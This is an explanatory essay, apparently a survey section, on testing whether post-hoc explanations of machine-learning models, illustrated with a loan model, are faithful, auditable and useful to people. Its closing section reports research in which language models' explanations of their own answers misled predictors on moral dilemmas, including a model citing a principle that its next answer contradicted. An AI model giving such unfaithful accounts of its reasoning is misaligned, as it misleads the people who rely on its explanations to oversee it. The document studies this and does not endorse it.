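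The known answer is also reliable only if the edit worked. In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava edited the model by stating the false fact in its instructions, without changing its weights. They then tested whether the matching explanation was more predictable for each copy than the other explanation. It nearly always was on facts, but less than half the time on analogies, where the edits contradicted well-known facts about capital cities. CC-SHAP's scores of 0.939 and 0.318 on analogies are therefore little evidence for or against it. Even a successful edit doesn't guarantee that the model used the new fact to reach its answer, so this approach has the same weakness as planted features.

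### An irrelevant feature that the model needs

All these tests assume we can say which features an explanation should mention. That can be unclear even when we know the model's formula.

Suppose a lender looks at two fields, the applicant's bank balance and how much of this month's pay she has not yet spent. Half of all applicants have £2,000 in savings and will repay. The other half have no savings and will default. In both groups, half the people have £2,000 of unspent pay and half have none, depending only on the day of the month when they apply. The balance is savings plus unspent pay. In thousands of pounds, the lender's model computes

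$$s(x) = 2 - \text{balance} + \text{unspent pay}$$

and refuses anyone who scores above 1. Everyone who will default scores 2 and everyone who will repay scores 0, so the model is always right. From the balance alone, it could be right at most 75% of the time, because a balance of £2,000 might be savings or might be pay. Unspent pay alone is no better than a coin toss. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable: it is unrelated to the outcome, but it improves the prediction by cancelling noise in another feature.

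One applicant has a balance of £2,000, all of it unspent pay. The model gives her a score of 2 and refuses her. The average applicant has a balance of £2,000, unspent pay of £1,000 and a score of 1. Relative to this average, her balance contributes nothing and her unspent pay contributes +1. The attribution therefore assigns the refusal entirely to unspent pay, which has nothing to do with repayment.

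The attribution describes the model correctly. If we change her unspent pay to zero and leave her balance alone, the score falls to 0 and she gets the loan. The attribution would score well on both comprehensiveness and infidelity. But it is misleading about the world, since people with unspent pay default no more often than anyone else. She also can't improve her chances by waiting until the end of the month, because by then she will have spent the money, both fields will be zero, and her score will still be 2. Sarpong and Commey warn that attributions support causal conclusions only under assumptions about how the data arise, assumptions that researchers rarely state.

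Other definitions give different results. If SHAP fills in an unknown field from applicants with the same value in the known field, instead of from all applicants, knowing either field alone doesn't change the expected score, but knowing both raises it by 1, so each field gets +0.5. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) tentatively defines a feature as important if it is statistically associated with the outcome. By that definition, unspent pay is not important.

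*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) tested explainers on artificial data with suppressor variables and found that various methods could not reject the suppressors as unimportant. This is a failure if a scientist is using a diagnostic model to look for signs of a disease, because the explainer may point to a measurement that has no connection with the disease. But the explainers were right to give the suppressor weight if the question is what the model relies on.

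The dispute also affects planted features. Zhou and colleagues expect almost no attribution outside the altered area. But if the alteration brightens part of a photograph, a network may have to compare that part with the rest to detect the change. The network would then need the rest of the photograph even though it carries no information about the label. Some of the 31% of attribution that SHAP placed outside the altered areas may therefore have been correct.

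*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), by Haufe and others, argues that researchers should state formally what problem an explanation is meant to solve before they build a method, so that everybody can agree on what counts as a correct answer. The example supports this argument, because +1, +0.5 and 0 are all defensible answers for unspent pay until somebody chooses the question. But that doesn't mean association with the outcome is the right choice. The US credit rule requires the factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and those depend on the model. A refusal letter to this applicant would have to mention her unspent pay, even if that looked strange to her.

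## What an outside auditor can verify from explanations alone

A refused applicant can't run most of the tests described so far. She can't retrain the lender's model or look inside it, and the lender may not let her submit altered applications. She has only her application, the decision and an explanatory letter from a lender that wants to look fair. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that explanations produced after the fact don't serve their purpose when the provider and the recipient have opposing interests. The provider controls both the model and the explainer, and researchers have shown that providers can manipulate common explainers to produce innocuous reasons.

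An organization could still collect letters from many applicants and check them against each other. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg work out how many letters it would need.

### Regions and local classifiers

A local explanation can be treated as a pair $(R_x, g_x)$. The region $R_x$ is a set of inputs that contains $x$, and $g_x$ is a simple classifier that is supposed to match the model inside that region. For an anchor, the region is a box and $g_x$ gives the same decision everywhere in it. A gradient implies a linear classifier in a small ball around $x$, although explainers rarely report the ball's size. LIME explanations have a similar form.

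The local loss is the share of inputs in the region that the local classifier gets wrong:

$$L(x) = \Pr_{x' \sim \mu}\big(g_x(x') \ne f(x') \mid x' \in R_x\big).$$

The local mass, $\mu(R_x)$, is the share of all inputs that fall in the region. Suppose the lender tells our applicant that the model refuses people with an income below £36,000 and a debt above £10,000. If 2% of applicants meet both conditions and the model refuses 97% of them, the local mass is 0.02 and the local loss is 0.03.

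To score a whole explainer, the auditor picks a threshold $\gamma$ and computes $L_\gamma$, the share of applicants whose local loss is at least $\gamma$. This is more informative than the average local loss, which is 5% if every letter is wrong about 5% of the people in its region, but also if one letter in ten is wrong about half of them and the rest are wrong about no one. With $\gamma = 0.2$, $L_\gamma$ is 0 in the first case and 10% in the second.

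Local mass doesn't measure an explanation's quality. A region that contains only $x$ guarantees a loss of zero but makes the explanation uninformative, and a region that contains every input would require $g_x$ to replace the whole model. The important quantity for the auditor is the smallest local mass that any input receives, which Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg call the explainer's locality, $\lambda$.

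They contrast this setting with the framework of Dasgupta and colleagues, which they describe as comparing inputs that received identical explanations. That is true of its consistency measure, but its sufficiency measure already uses regions, and for an anchor the local loss is one minus the local sufficiency. The newer framework differs in allowing local classifiers that aren't constant and in covering what an auditor could achieve with any calculation. Dasgupta and colleagues had shown that an auditor can learn nothing from explanations that never repeat and have no content. Here the explanations have content, so two applicants with different letters can be evidence about each other if one falls in the other's region.

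### How many applications the auditor needs

The auditor in this framework has to estimate $L_\gamma$ from $n$ random applications from $\mu$, along with their decisions and explanations. It can't choose the applications.

Suppose an application has 20 independent, uniformly distributed fields, and a rule restricts each field to half of its range. Only $2^{-20}$ of all applicants, or about one in a million, would fall in the box defined by these conditions. A reliable estimate for the box requires about 600 people in it, so the auditor would need about 630 million applications. If the rule restricted only three fields, the box would hold one applicant in eight, and 4,800 applications would be enough.

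The auditor doesn't have to be exact. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg allow it two tolerances. Local losses between $\gamma(1-\epsilon_1)$ and $\gamma(1+\epsilon_1)$ may count as either above or below the threshold, and the estimated share may be off by a further $\epsilon_2$. Theorem 4.2 gives an upper bound on the number of applications that are enough to meet these tolerances with high probability. Leaving out logarithmic factors, it is

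$$\frac{1}{\epsilon_2^2} + \frac{1}{\lambda \gamma^2 \epsilon_1^2}.$$

The auditor splits the applications into two groups, one whose letters it will test and one that supplies the comparisons. For each letter in the first group, it finds the applications in the second group that fall in the letter's region and measures the local classifier's error rate on them. It then reports the share of tested letters whose error rate exceeds $\gamma$.

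With $\gamma = 0.2$, $\epsilon_1 = 0.25$, $\epsilon_2 = 0.1$ and a 10% risk of failure, the algorithm tests about 29,000 letters and needs about 2,000 comparisons for each. A comparison group of a little over 100,000 is enough if every region contains at least 2% of applicants, but the group must be about two billion if each region contains one applicant in a million.

Theorem 4.1 gives a lower bound that no auditor can beat. Take tolerances below 1/48, a threshold below 1/3, and any distribution in which at least one feature varies continuously. For every auditor there is then a model and an explainer with locality $\lambda$ such that, if the auditor receives no more than

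$$\frac{c_0}{\epsilon} \cdot \Big(\frac{1}{\lambda}\Big)^{1 - c_1 \epsilon}$$

applications, its estimate misses the tolerances with probability at least 1/3. Here $\epsilon$ is the larger of the two tolerances, $c_0$ and $c_1$ are fixed constants, and the proof also assumes that $\lambda$ is smaller than $\epsilon_2^2$. The explainer can be as plain as a set of boxes with one decision each.

An auditor that can't measure any single box accurately may not be able to estimate the share of bad letters by combining rough evidence from thousands of boxes. Suppose two lenders send letters that all claim the model refuses everyone in the recipient's box. At the first lender, the claim is wrong for 10% of the people in every box. At the second, it is right for everyone in half of the boxes and wrong for 20% of the people in the other half. With a threshold of 0.15, none of the first lender's letters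 are bad, but half of the second lender's are. An auditor that sees one person from each box will find the claim wrong about 10% of the time at either lender, however many boxes it samples.

Two people from each box would be enough to tell these lenders apart, since both would be exceptions in 1% of boxes at the first lender and in 2% at the second. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore construct two sets of error rates with the same average and the same average square, cube and so on up to the power $2m-1$, but with different shares of boxes above the threshold. For fewer than $2m$ people in a box, the probability of any pattern of right and wrong claims is a polynomial in the box's error rate of degree below $2m$, so its average across boxes is the same in both cases. The auditor's data therefore can't distinguish the two cases until it finds $2m$ people in a single box. Smaller tolerances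 allow a larger $m$, and the number of random applications needed to find $2m$ people in one box then approaches $1/\lambda$.

With both tolerances at 0.01 and a locality of one in a million, the constants in the proof imply that about 13,000 applications are too few. The algorithm would use billions, so the theorems leave the true requirement quite uncertain at this size. With more features, this gap stops mattering because even the lower bound is more than an auditor could collect. For a rule that halves the range of 100 fields, the auditor would need more than $10^{26}$ applications.

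The explainer in the proof oddly claims the same decision for everybody in every box, including people who got the opposite decision and would immediately notice the contradiction. They would know that some letters are wrong, but not how common badly wrong letters are, which the auditor has to estimate.

Some of the difficulty also comes from estimating the share of local losses above a threshold, which is harder than estimating the average local loss. If the population is divided into non-overlapping boxes that each hold one millionth of it, about 36,000 applications contain around 600 pairs of people in the same box. The fraction of pairs with different decisions estimates the average loss of rules that predict each recipient's own decision. An organization with 36,000 letters could therefore detect an explainer that is badly wrong on average, but not one that is badly wrong for only a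 few people.

### Which explainers have regions large enough

Locality is very small for some common explainers. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove this for linear explanations of an artificial model whose inputs lie on three concentric spheres. The model gives one label to the middle sphere and the other label to the inner and outer ones. In a large ball around a point on the outer sphere, the data curves too much for a linear classifier to fit the model well, while a ball small enough to avoid this contains almost no data. Theorem 5.1 shows that in $d$ dimensions, either the local loss is at least 1/6 or the local mass is at most $3^{1-d}$, which is one ninth for three features and less than one in a billion for 20.

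The argument for photographs is less formal. A map of important pixels is so specific to the picture it explains that the linear classifier it implies would work on almost no other natural picture. The anchor search is designed to cover as many inputs as possible, but for photographs its regions consist mostly of unrealistic composites, so few real photographs fall in them.

On tables with few fields, anchors can have broad regions, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that an auditor could check them. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that collectives of users can never audit explanations. Their upper bound implies that a large consumer group could audit a lender whose rules each cover 2% of applicants, but only if the lender keeps every rule broad. If the auditor skips letters with too few comparisons, a dishonest lender can put its false reasons in narrow rules, so the auditor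 should report how many letters it skipped.

SHAP falls outside the framework because it isn't clear which region an attribution covers or what classifier it implies there. The neighborhood that Han and colleagues assign to SHAP consists of altered inputs, so an auditor who sees only real applications has little or no data from it. The auditor can check that the attributions and the base value add up to the score, if the lender discloses all three. But this check wouldn't expose a lender that moved postcode's attribution to income, because the total would stay the same.

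### What more access would change

The lower bound depends on the auditor receiving random applications. An auditor who can choose which applications to submit can generate 600 inside a single box and count the decisions, however rare such applicants are. The auditor would have to know the population well enough to make those applications realistic, since local loss is an average over real applicants. A dishonest lender might also recognize the test applications and treat them differently.

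With a copy of the model, the auditor could run these tests privately and as often as it liked. It would still have to confirm that the copy is the model used to decide real applications, and a sample of past decisions would help. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg see a third-party auditor with more access, perhaps to the model's parameters or training data, as the only way forward. They leave open which kinds of access would be enough.

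Even a successful audit would establish only that the local classifiers match the model. They consider this match necessary but not sufficient for trust, because a provider can give explanations that match the model and still mislead people.

### What a true explanation teaches

Suppose now that the lender is honest and every explanation is correct. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) assess how much the auditor learns about the model from one explanation by comparing what the auditor could rule out before and after reading it. Their paper, *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, has since been retitled *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*.

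Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the class of models that the auditor considers possible. Our applicant's score rules out every model that would have given her a different one. The explanation may rule out more:

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} = \{h \in \mathcal{F} : h(x) = s(x)\},$$

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}} = \{h \in \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} : h \text{ has the same explanation at } x\}.$$

Ruling out a few models isn't enough, because the ones that remain might still be able to do anything. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative only if it lowers the Rademacher complexity of the class, a standard measure of how well a class of functions can fit random noise. Draw $n$ inputs $z_1, \dots, z_n$, toss a coin for each to get a label $\sigma_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$, and find the function in the class that best matches the coins:

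$$R_n(\mathcal{F}) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{h \in \mathcal{F}} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i\, h(z_i)\Big].$$

An explanation is informative if $R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}})$ is strictly below $R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}})$. "The model refused your application" fails this test because it rules out nothing beyond what the decision already ruled out. Since this explanation is perfectly consistent, measuring consistency alone would not reveal that it is uninformative.

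The gradient of the loan model is −2 for income, +1 for debt and −1 for years in the job. An auditor who already knows that the model is linear can use this gradient and the applicant's score of 80 to work out the constant, 120, and so the entire formula.

Now suppose the auditor knows only that the model is differentiable and that its scores stay within fixed limits. For any labels the coins produce, we can take the function that matches them best and bend it near our applicant until it has the required gradient there. The bend can be confined to a neighborhood small enough to miss all $n$ sampled inputs, so the function fits the coins as well as before. The gradient therefore doesn't reduce the complexity of the class at all. The true model is the same linear formula in both cases, so the auditor's knowledge that the model is simple makes the gradient informative.

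Near-linearity isn't enough either. Adding $0.01 \sin(10{,}000 \times \text{income})$ to the loan formula changes no score by more than a hundredth of a point, but the slope in income can then be anywhere between −102 and +98, depending on the last few pence of the applicant's salary.

### SHAP, anchors and counterfactuals

Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, even though it averages the model's scores over a large part of the population. Apart from the overall average score, SHAP values depend only on inputs that share at least one exact value with the applicant, such as forms that combine her income of £30,000 with somebody else's debt. If features vary continuously, no other sampled applicant has exactly her income. A deep enough tree can therefore give the sampled applicants any scores and still produce the given SHAP values by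 adjusting its scores for the remaining inputs. The proof requires continuous features, so it doesn't apply as it stands to a form that records time in a job in whole years, where many applicants share the same value.

The same thing happens with models that add up a separate function of each field. SHAP recovers each field's contribution exactly in such models, which is usually considered its best case. But if the separate functions can be arbitrarily jagged, an auditor who learns that a debt of £25,000 contributed 13 points still can't infer what a debt of £24,999 would contribute.

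An anchor describes a whole box, but it is also uninformative for trees of unlimited depth if its precision is below 1. For any sample of applicants, there is a tree with 95% precision in the box whose exceptions are exactly the sampled applicants there whose labels differ from the anchor's prediction.

I would not conclude from this that such an anchor is useless, and the reason lies in the order of the steps.

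In the definition, the sample is drawn first and a model is then chosen to fit it, whereas an auditor faces one fixed model. If the auditor draws a new applicant from the box, that model refuses the application with 95% probability, which is what sufficiency measures. An anchor with a precision of 1 is also informative under the definition, because it determines the decision for everyone in a region that real applicants fall into.

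Counterfactuals also differ in how much an auditor can learn from them. If the lender tells our applicant that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000, the auditor learns how the model treats one other application. That is uninformative when the class of possible models is large. If the lender also guarantees that no closer application succeeds, the auditor learns the decision for every application within that distance, which is informative even for very large classes. In practice, counterfactual software searches for a nearby application that succeeds but does not guarantee that it is the closest.

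### Restoring the information

A provider can make explanations informative by disclosing certain limits on the model. For gradients, the provider has to disclose limits on both how steep the model can be and how quickly its slope can change. For SHAP and imperfect anchors, a limit on the depth of the tree is enough if the sample size $n$ in the definition is large.

Alternatively, the lender can attach a guarantee to the explanation. Günther and colleagues define a locally stable explanation as one that comes with a radius and a limit on how fast the explanation changes within it. Suppose the lender guarantees that, within 10 units of our applicant, the gradient changes by at most 0.1 per unit, where a unit is £1,000 or one year. An otherwise identical applicant who earns £10,000 more would score 60 if the gradient stayed constant. Under the guarantee, that estimate is off by at most $0.1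 \times 10^2 / 2 = 5$ points, so she must score between 55 and 65 and be refused. Anyone who finds that such an applicant received a loan has shown that the lender made a false statement. But the guarantee covers infinitely many possible applications, so an auditor who distrusts the lender can't confirm it from a sample.

The definition covers only whether an explanation carries information, not how much or about what. In the proof for shallow trees, the information comes from SHAP values adding up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average. An auditor can subtract the sum of +24, +13 and −2 from the applicant's score to get the average score, 45. That alone can make the explanation informative, even though it reveals nothing about the role of income. Günther and colleagues leave measuring the amount of information to future work.

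### Guessing the model's behavior from attributions

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, study whether someone can use an attribution to infer how the model responds when a feature changes. Their result covers attributions that are complete, meaning they add up to the difference between the score and a reference score, and linear, meaning the attribution for the sum of two models is the sum of their attributions. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions. If the class of possible models is moderately rich, as it is for neural networks, inferences from these attributions can be no better than random guessing.

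For example, two versions of the loan model could differ only in how they treat income. In the first, the score falls by two points for every extra £1,000. In the second, it rises by one point per £1,000 between £30,000 and £33,000, then falls by three points per £1,000 up to £42,000. In both versions, our applicant's income of £30,000 adds 24 points relative to an income of £42,000, so the attributions are identical. But a £2,000 raise would lower her score by four points in the first version and increase it by two in the second. An auditor who sees only the +24 therefore can't tell whether a small raise would increase or lower her score.

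Resubmitting her form with an income of £32,000 would answer the question. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of direct test because, once someone has defined the question, repeated evaluations of the model can work better than a complicated attribution.

*Regional Explanations*, by Amoukou and Brunel, also finds fundamental limits on how reliably LIME and local Shapley values detect the features that matter for one prediction. These limits remain even when the features are independent and the calculations are exact, so better software wouldn't remove them.

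### Audits with an honest provider

An auditor can verify more when they choose the inputs and can trust the answers. In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) consider an auditor who wants to know whether a hidden model is sensitive to a particular feature, such as a postcode. The model is sensitive if two applications that differ only in postcode can get different decisions. The auditor knows the model's type, and the provider answers each query with the true decision and a true explanation.

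Without explanations, the auditor can test random pairs of applications that differ only in postcode. If 1% of such pairs get different decisions, testing about 300 pairs gives a 95% chance of finding at least one that does.

For a linear model, a single counterfactual is enough to show which fields the model uses and their relative weights. The closest application with a different decision, measured by straight-line distance, lies in the direction of the model's weights. For our applicant, that application has an income of £40,000, a debt of £20,000 and ten years in the job, and it scores exactly 50. The changes are +10, −5 and +5. A field that the model ignored would not have changed, so the auditor can see that the model uses all three and gives income twice the weight of each of the others.

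This depends on the distance measure. When we added up the changes in each field instead, the closest successful application had an income of £45,000 and was otherwise the same. An auditor who applied the one-query method to that counterfactual would wrongly conclude that the model ignores debt.

Anchors don't help in the worst case, because a true anchor may cover only inputs whose decisions the auditor could already have deduced. Yadav and colleagues found that more typical anchors help a lot. On the Adult census data, the auditor needed less than half as many queries to learn a linear model with the same accuracy. They simulated these anchors as boxes of fixed size around each query, so anchors found by an actual search might give a different result.

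For decision trees, the provider returns the path that the input took. The auditor checks whether the path includes the feature in question, and if not, changes a value to explore another branch. In the worst case it has to visit the whole tree, but it usually finishes much sooner. These are averages over 1,000 runs:

| Data (depth of tree) | Feature in question | Nodes in tree | Queries with paths | Queries at random |
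|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (9) | gender | 188 | 11 | 248 |
| Credit default (9) | sex | 234 | 17 | 176 |
| Credit default (15) | sex | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |
| Forest (15) | wilderness area | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |

Explanations no longer reduce the number of queries an auditor needs if the provider lies. If the provider answers every query using a model other than its real one, the auditor cannot detect this, and Yadav and colleagues suggest giving the real model to a trusted third party. If only the explanations are false, the auditor can test an anchor by sampling inputs inside its box. By their formula, measuring one anchor's precision to within 0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 18,000 samples. The 300 random pairs would have answered the original question without any explanations, and Yadav and colleagues recommend that approach when the provider is likely to lie.

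### Worst cases and ordinary models

The impossibility results concern what could happen with some model in a large class, such as all differentiable functions. A lender's model has to predict well on new applicants, which rules out most of the jagged functions in the proofs. Günther and colleagues themselves note that researchers have built accurate image classifiers with low curvature. The decision tree experiments also suggest that the worst case is not typical, since the average audit took a small fraction of the worst-case number of queries.

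This reply works well for a developer debugging her own model, because she can measure how smooth the model is and decide how far to trust a gradient. It is weaker for an outside auditor, because the provider picks the model and the auditor has no independent evidence that it is ordinary. The tree experiments also assumed that the provider was honest and that the auditor knew the model was a tree.

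Another objection is that an explanation only has to account for one decision, not reveal how the model treats other people. Günther and colleagues answer that every practical explainer computes its output from the model's behavior on other inputs, so the explanation necessarily restricts what that behavior can be. That makes it reasonable to ask what an explanation reveals about other people's decisions, but one that tells an auditor nothing about them can still be useful to its recipient. For example, a refused applicant can use the information that £45,000 would have been enough.

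### The right to an explanation in the EU

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that organizations base on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, who must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organization then has to explain, clearly and meaningfully, the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right does not apply where other EU law already provides one, and the law can make exceptions.

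Under the original Act, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. As the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for others. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so it isn't obvious whether an applicant can rely on it before December 2027.

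Like the US rule on credit notices, Article 86 doesn't prescribe a method of explanation. Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that current local explanations would be appropriate under the Act without added information, such as a guarantee of local stability. Their theorems don't settle that legal question, because Article 86 requires the main elements of one decision, while their definition concerns what an explanation reveals about the rest of the model. The auditing bounds are a more direct problem for anyone who wants to contest a decision. Article 86 entitles an applicant to an explanation from the lender but not to access to the model, without which she may be unable to show that the explanation is false.

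## Testing whether people can predict the model

An explanation can be true of a model without helping people predict what the model will do. Researchers test whether an explanation helps by asking people to predict the model's outputs. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, call a model simulatable when a person can predict its behavior on new inputs. If explanations improve people's predictions, those people have learned something about the model.

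### Running the experiment

A lender could run the experiment as follows:

1. Participants study some past applications along with the model's decisions.
2. They predict the model's decisions on new applications.
3. They study the past applications again, this time with explanations.
4. They predict the decisions on the new applications again.

The gain is their accuracy in step 4 minus their accuracy in step 2. Alternatively, the lender can recruit two groups, show explanations to only one, and compare the groups' accuracy.

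This version of the test is called forward simulation. In counterfactual simulation, participants see one application with its decision and explanation, then predict the decision on an altered version of it.

Suppose participants see our applicant's refusal with the attributions +24 for income, +13 for debt and −2 for years in the job. The tester then raises her income to the average of £42,000. Her score falls from 80 to 56, but the cutoff is 50, so the model still refuses her. A participant who assumes that the largest attribution decides the outcome will wrongly predict that she gets the loan. Another participant, who also knows her original score and the cutoff, can subtract 24 from 80 and predict the refusal. Both saw the same correct attributions, but the first lacked the score and cutoff needed to work out the result.

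### Ruling out easy answers

High accuracy alone doesn't show that the explanations helped. If the lender refuses 70% of applicants, a participant who always predicts a refusal is right 70% of the time. Common sense also helps, because most people would expect a lender to refuse someone with a low income and large debts. The tester therefore has to measure how well people do with the same examples and no explanations. Hase and Bansal report that no earlier evaluation had included this control.

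Half of the test inputs were ones the model got wrong, so participants who ignored the model and gave the true answer would be right only half the time. Participants also had to answer every question. If they could have skipped some, an explainer with very narrow rules would have looked good because people would have answered only where a rule applied.

The remaining control prevents explanations from revealing the answer. LIME's output, for example, can include the model's predicted probability, so anyone who sees the explanation for a test input can read off the prediction. In the forward test, Hase and Bansal therefore showed explanations only for the study examples. In the counterfactual test, they showed an explanation of the original input but not of the altered one.

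### Thirty-two students

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, and collected more than 2,100 predictions. The models were neural networks that classified film reviews and US census records. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples and then predicted the outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs, without looking back at the examples.

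Two of the five explainers were LIME and anchors. The prototype explainer showed the stored example most similar to the input, and the decision-boundary explainer showed a series of edits that would change the prediction. The composite combined all four. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the same answers grouped first by type of data and then by type of test:

| | Film reviews | Census records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
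|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two changes were statistically significant at the 5% level: LIME on census records (p = 0.014) and the prototype explainer in the counterfactual test (p = 0.032). Both are weak evidence, because we would expect about one of the 20 comparisons to reach this level by chance, and neither would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons. However, the margins of error were between 8 and 13 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a gain of five points.

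The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's behavior. These ratings did not appear to predict how much the explanations helped in the counterfactual test. The composite was among the highest rated, but it did not clearly improve accuracy on either kind of data. This supports Jacovi and Goldberg's advice to keep people's opinions of an explanation out of tests of faithfulness.

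### Separate groups and a larger sample

Hase and Bansal's students predicted the model's outputs on the same inputs before and after seeing explanations, so some of their gains could have come from seeing the inputs twice. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) tested attribution maps for image classifiers on 1,150 participants and avoided this problem by using separate groups.

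They measure the usefulness of an explainer as a ratio. Let $\psi^{(K)}(x)$ be the prediction of a person who has studied $K$ examples with explanations, and $\psi^{(0)}(x)$ the prediction of a person who trained without explanations. Then

$$\text{Utility}_K = \frac{\Pr\big(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x)\big)}{\Pr\big(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x)\big)}.$$

If people are right 60% of the time without the maps and 75% of the time with them, the utility is 1.25. A value below 1 means the maps made people worse at predicting the classifier.

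Colin and colleagues found that the usefulness of each kind of map varied widely across the three settings they tried. None of the automatic faithfulness measures they checked could predict which maps would help people. The study compared so few explainers that it might have missed a moderate correlation. Still, someone choosing an explainer for people to use can't assume that the one with the best faithfulness score will be the most helpful.

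For pictures, a map might do well on the deletion test without helping people predict the network's output. A map that correctly marks an animal's head would pass the test, because removing the head lowers the network's score. But it may not show whether the network responded to the shape of the ears or the color of the fur, and a person needs to know that to predict the output for a new animal.

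### An ideal guesser and a real one

Consistency can also be interpreted as the accuracy of a decoder that guesses the model's decision from the explanation. But this decoder has two advantages over a participant. It sees the explanation for the input whose decision it has to guess, and it knows which decisions usually go with each explanation, which a participant has to learn from a few examples.

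Suppose a lender's letters contain one of $M$ arbitrary codes, all equally common. Each code always goes with the same decision, and half of the codes mean a refusal. Consistency is therefore 1. A participant studies $K$ letters and then sees the code on a new one. If she has seen it before, she knows the decision, and otherwise she has to guess. Her expected accuracy is

$$1 - \frac{1}{2}\Big(1 - \frac{1}{M}\Big)^K.$$

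With 50 codes and 16 letters to study, her expected accuracy is 64%. She would need about 114 letters to reach 95%. Small samples also made estimates of consistency too low, because those estimates, like her predictions, depend on finding an earlier case with the same explanation.

If the tester withholds the code for the new application, as in a forward test, the codes don't help the participant. The explanation "the model refused your application" also has perfect consistency, but it doesn't help her either, because she can already see the decisions on the study examples.

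An explanation can also have low consistency but high simulatability. The loan model's gradient has a consistency of only 0.58 if the lender refuses 30% of applicants. But a participant who knows the gradient, the constant 120 and the cutoff of 50 can work out the decision on any application. She can do this because the numbers have a meaning that she can apply to new cases, which consistency does not measure.

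Sufficiency does take meaning into account. A participant who reads "income below £36,000 and debt above £10,000" can apply the rule to applicants unlike any she has studied. But even a rule with a sufficiency of 1 won't help her if it has 30 conditions and she can't remember them.

### Explanations that models write about themselves

Researchers have also used simulatability to test the explanations that language models give in ordinary sentences. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang et al., 2026) evaluated 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Each model answered a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient with certain symptoms has heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other language models, the predictors, then guessed how that model would answer a question about a similar patient. They guessed once with the explanation and once without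 it, and saw the original question and answer both times.

The similar cases came from real records that differed from the original in at most two features. Mayne and colleagues chose real records because random edits can produce medically impossible patients. They used seven datasets and 1,000 pairs of questions from each.

A gain of five points means more if the predictors were already right 90% of the time than if they were right 60% of the time. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible, which gives the normalized simulatability gain:

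$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}.$$

A value of 1 means the explanations allowed perfect prediction, and a negative value means they misled the predictors. For one small model, Gemma 3 4B, accuracy rose from 70.4% to 81.2%. The gain was 10.8 points out of a possible 29.6, so the NSG was 37%, the highest of the 18 results. The lowest was 11%, for the tiny Qwen 3 0.6B. All 18 were positive and statistically significant.

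#### How much comes from self-knowledge

A plausible explanation from any source might help a predictor. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. They limited the comparison to the top three models from each family:

| Family of the model explained | NSG with its own explanations | NSG with another model's explanations |
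|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Self-explanations did better in every family, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide. But borrowed explanations produced between 88% and 95% of the gain, so most of it requires no access to the model being explained. The borrowed explanations may still have been accurate, since models that give the same answer could well do so for similar reasons.

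Some of the gain also came from reducing how often the predictors wrongly predicted that a model's answer would change. When a model gave the same answer to both questions, predictors without explanations made this error between 17% and 39% of the time. Explanations reduced this to between 12% and 20%. A confident argument for the original answer might have a similar effect even if it misdescribed the model's reasons.

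#### Where the explanations misled

The average NSG was 43% on a diabetes dataset but only 6% on Moral Machines, a set of dilemmas about which group of people a car should hit. NSG was significantly negative on those dilemmas for six of the 18 models: the two smallest Qwen models and all four Gemma models. Gemma 3 12B scored 34% overall but −30% on Moral Machines, so its overall score doesn't show that its explanations made predictors worse on moral questions.

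In one dilemma, going straight ahead would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men. A reader who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would go straight again.

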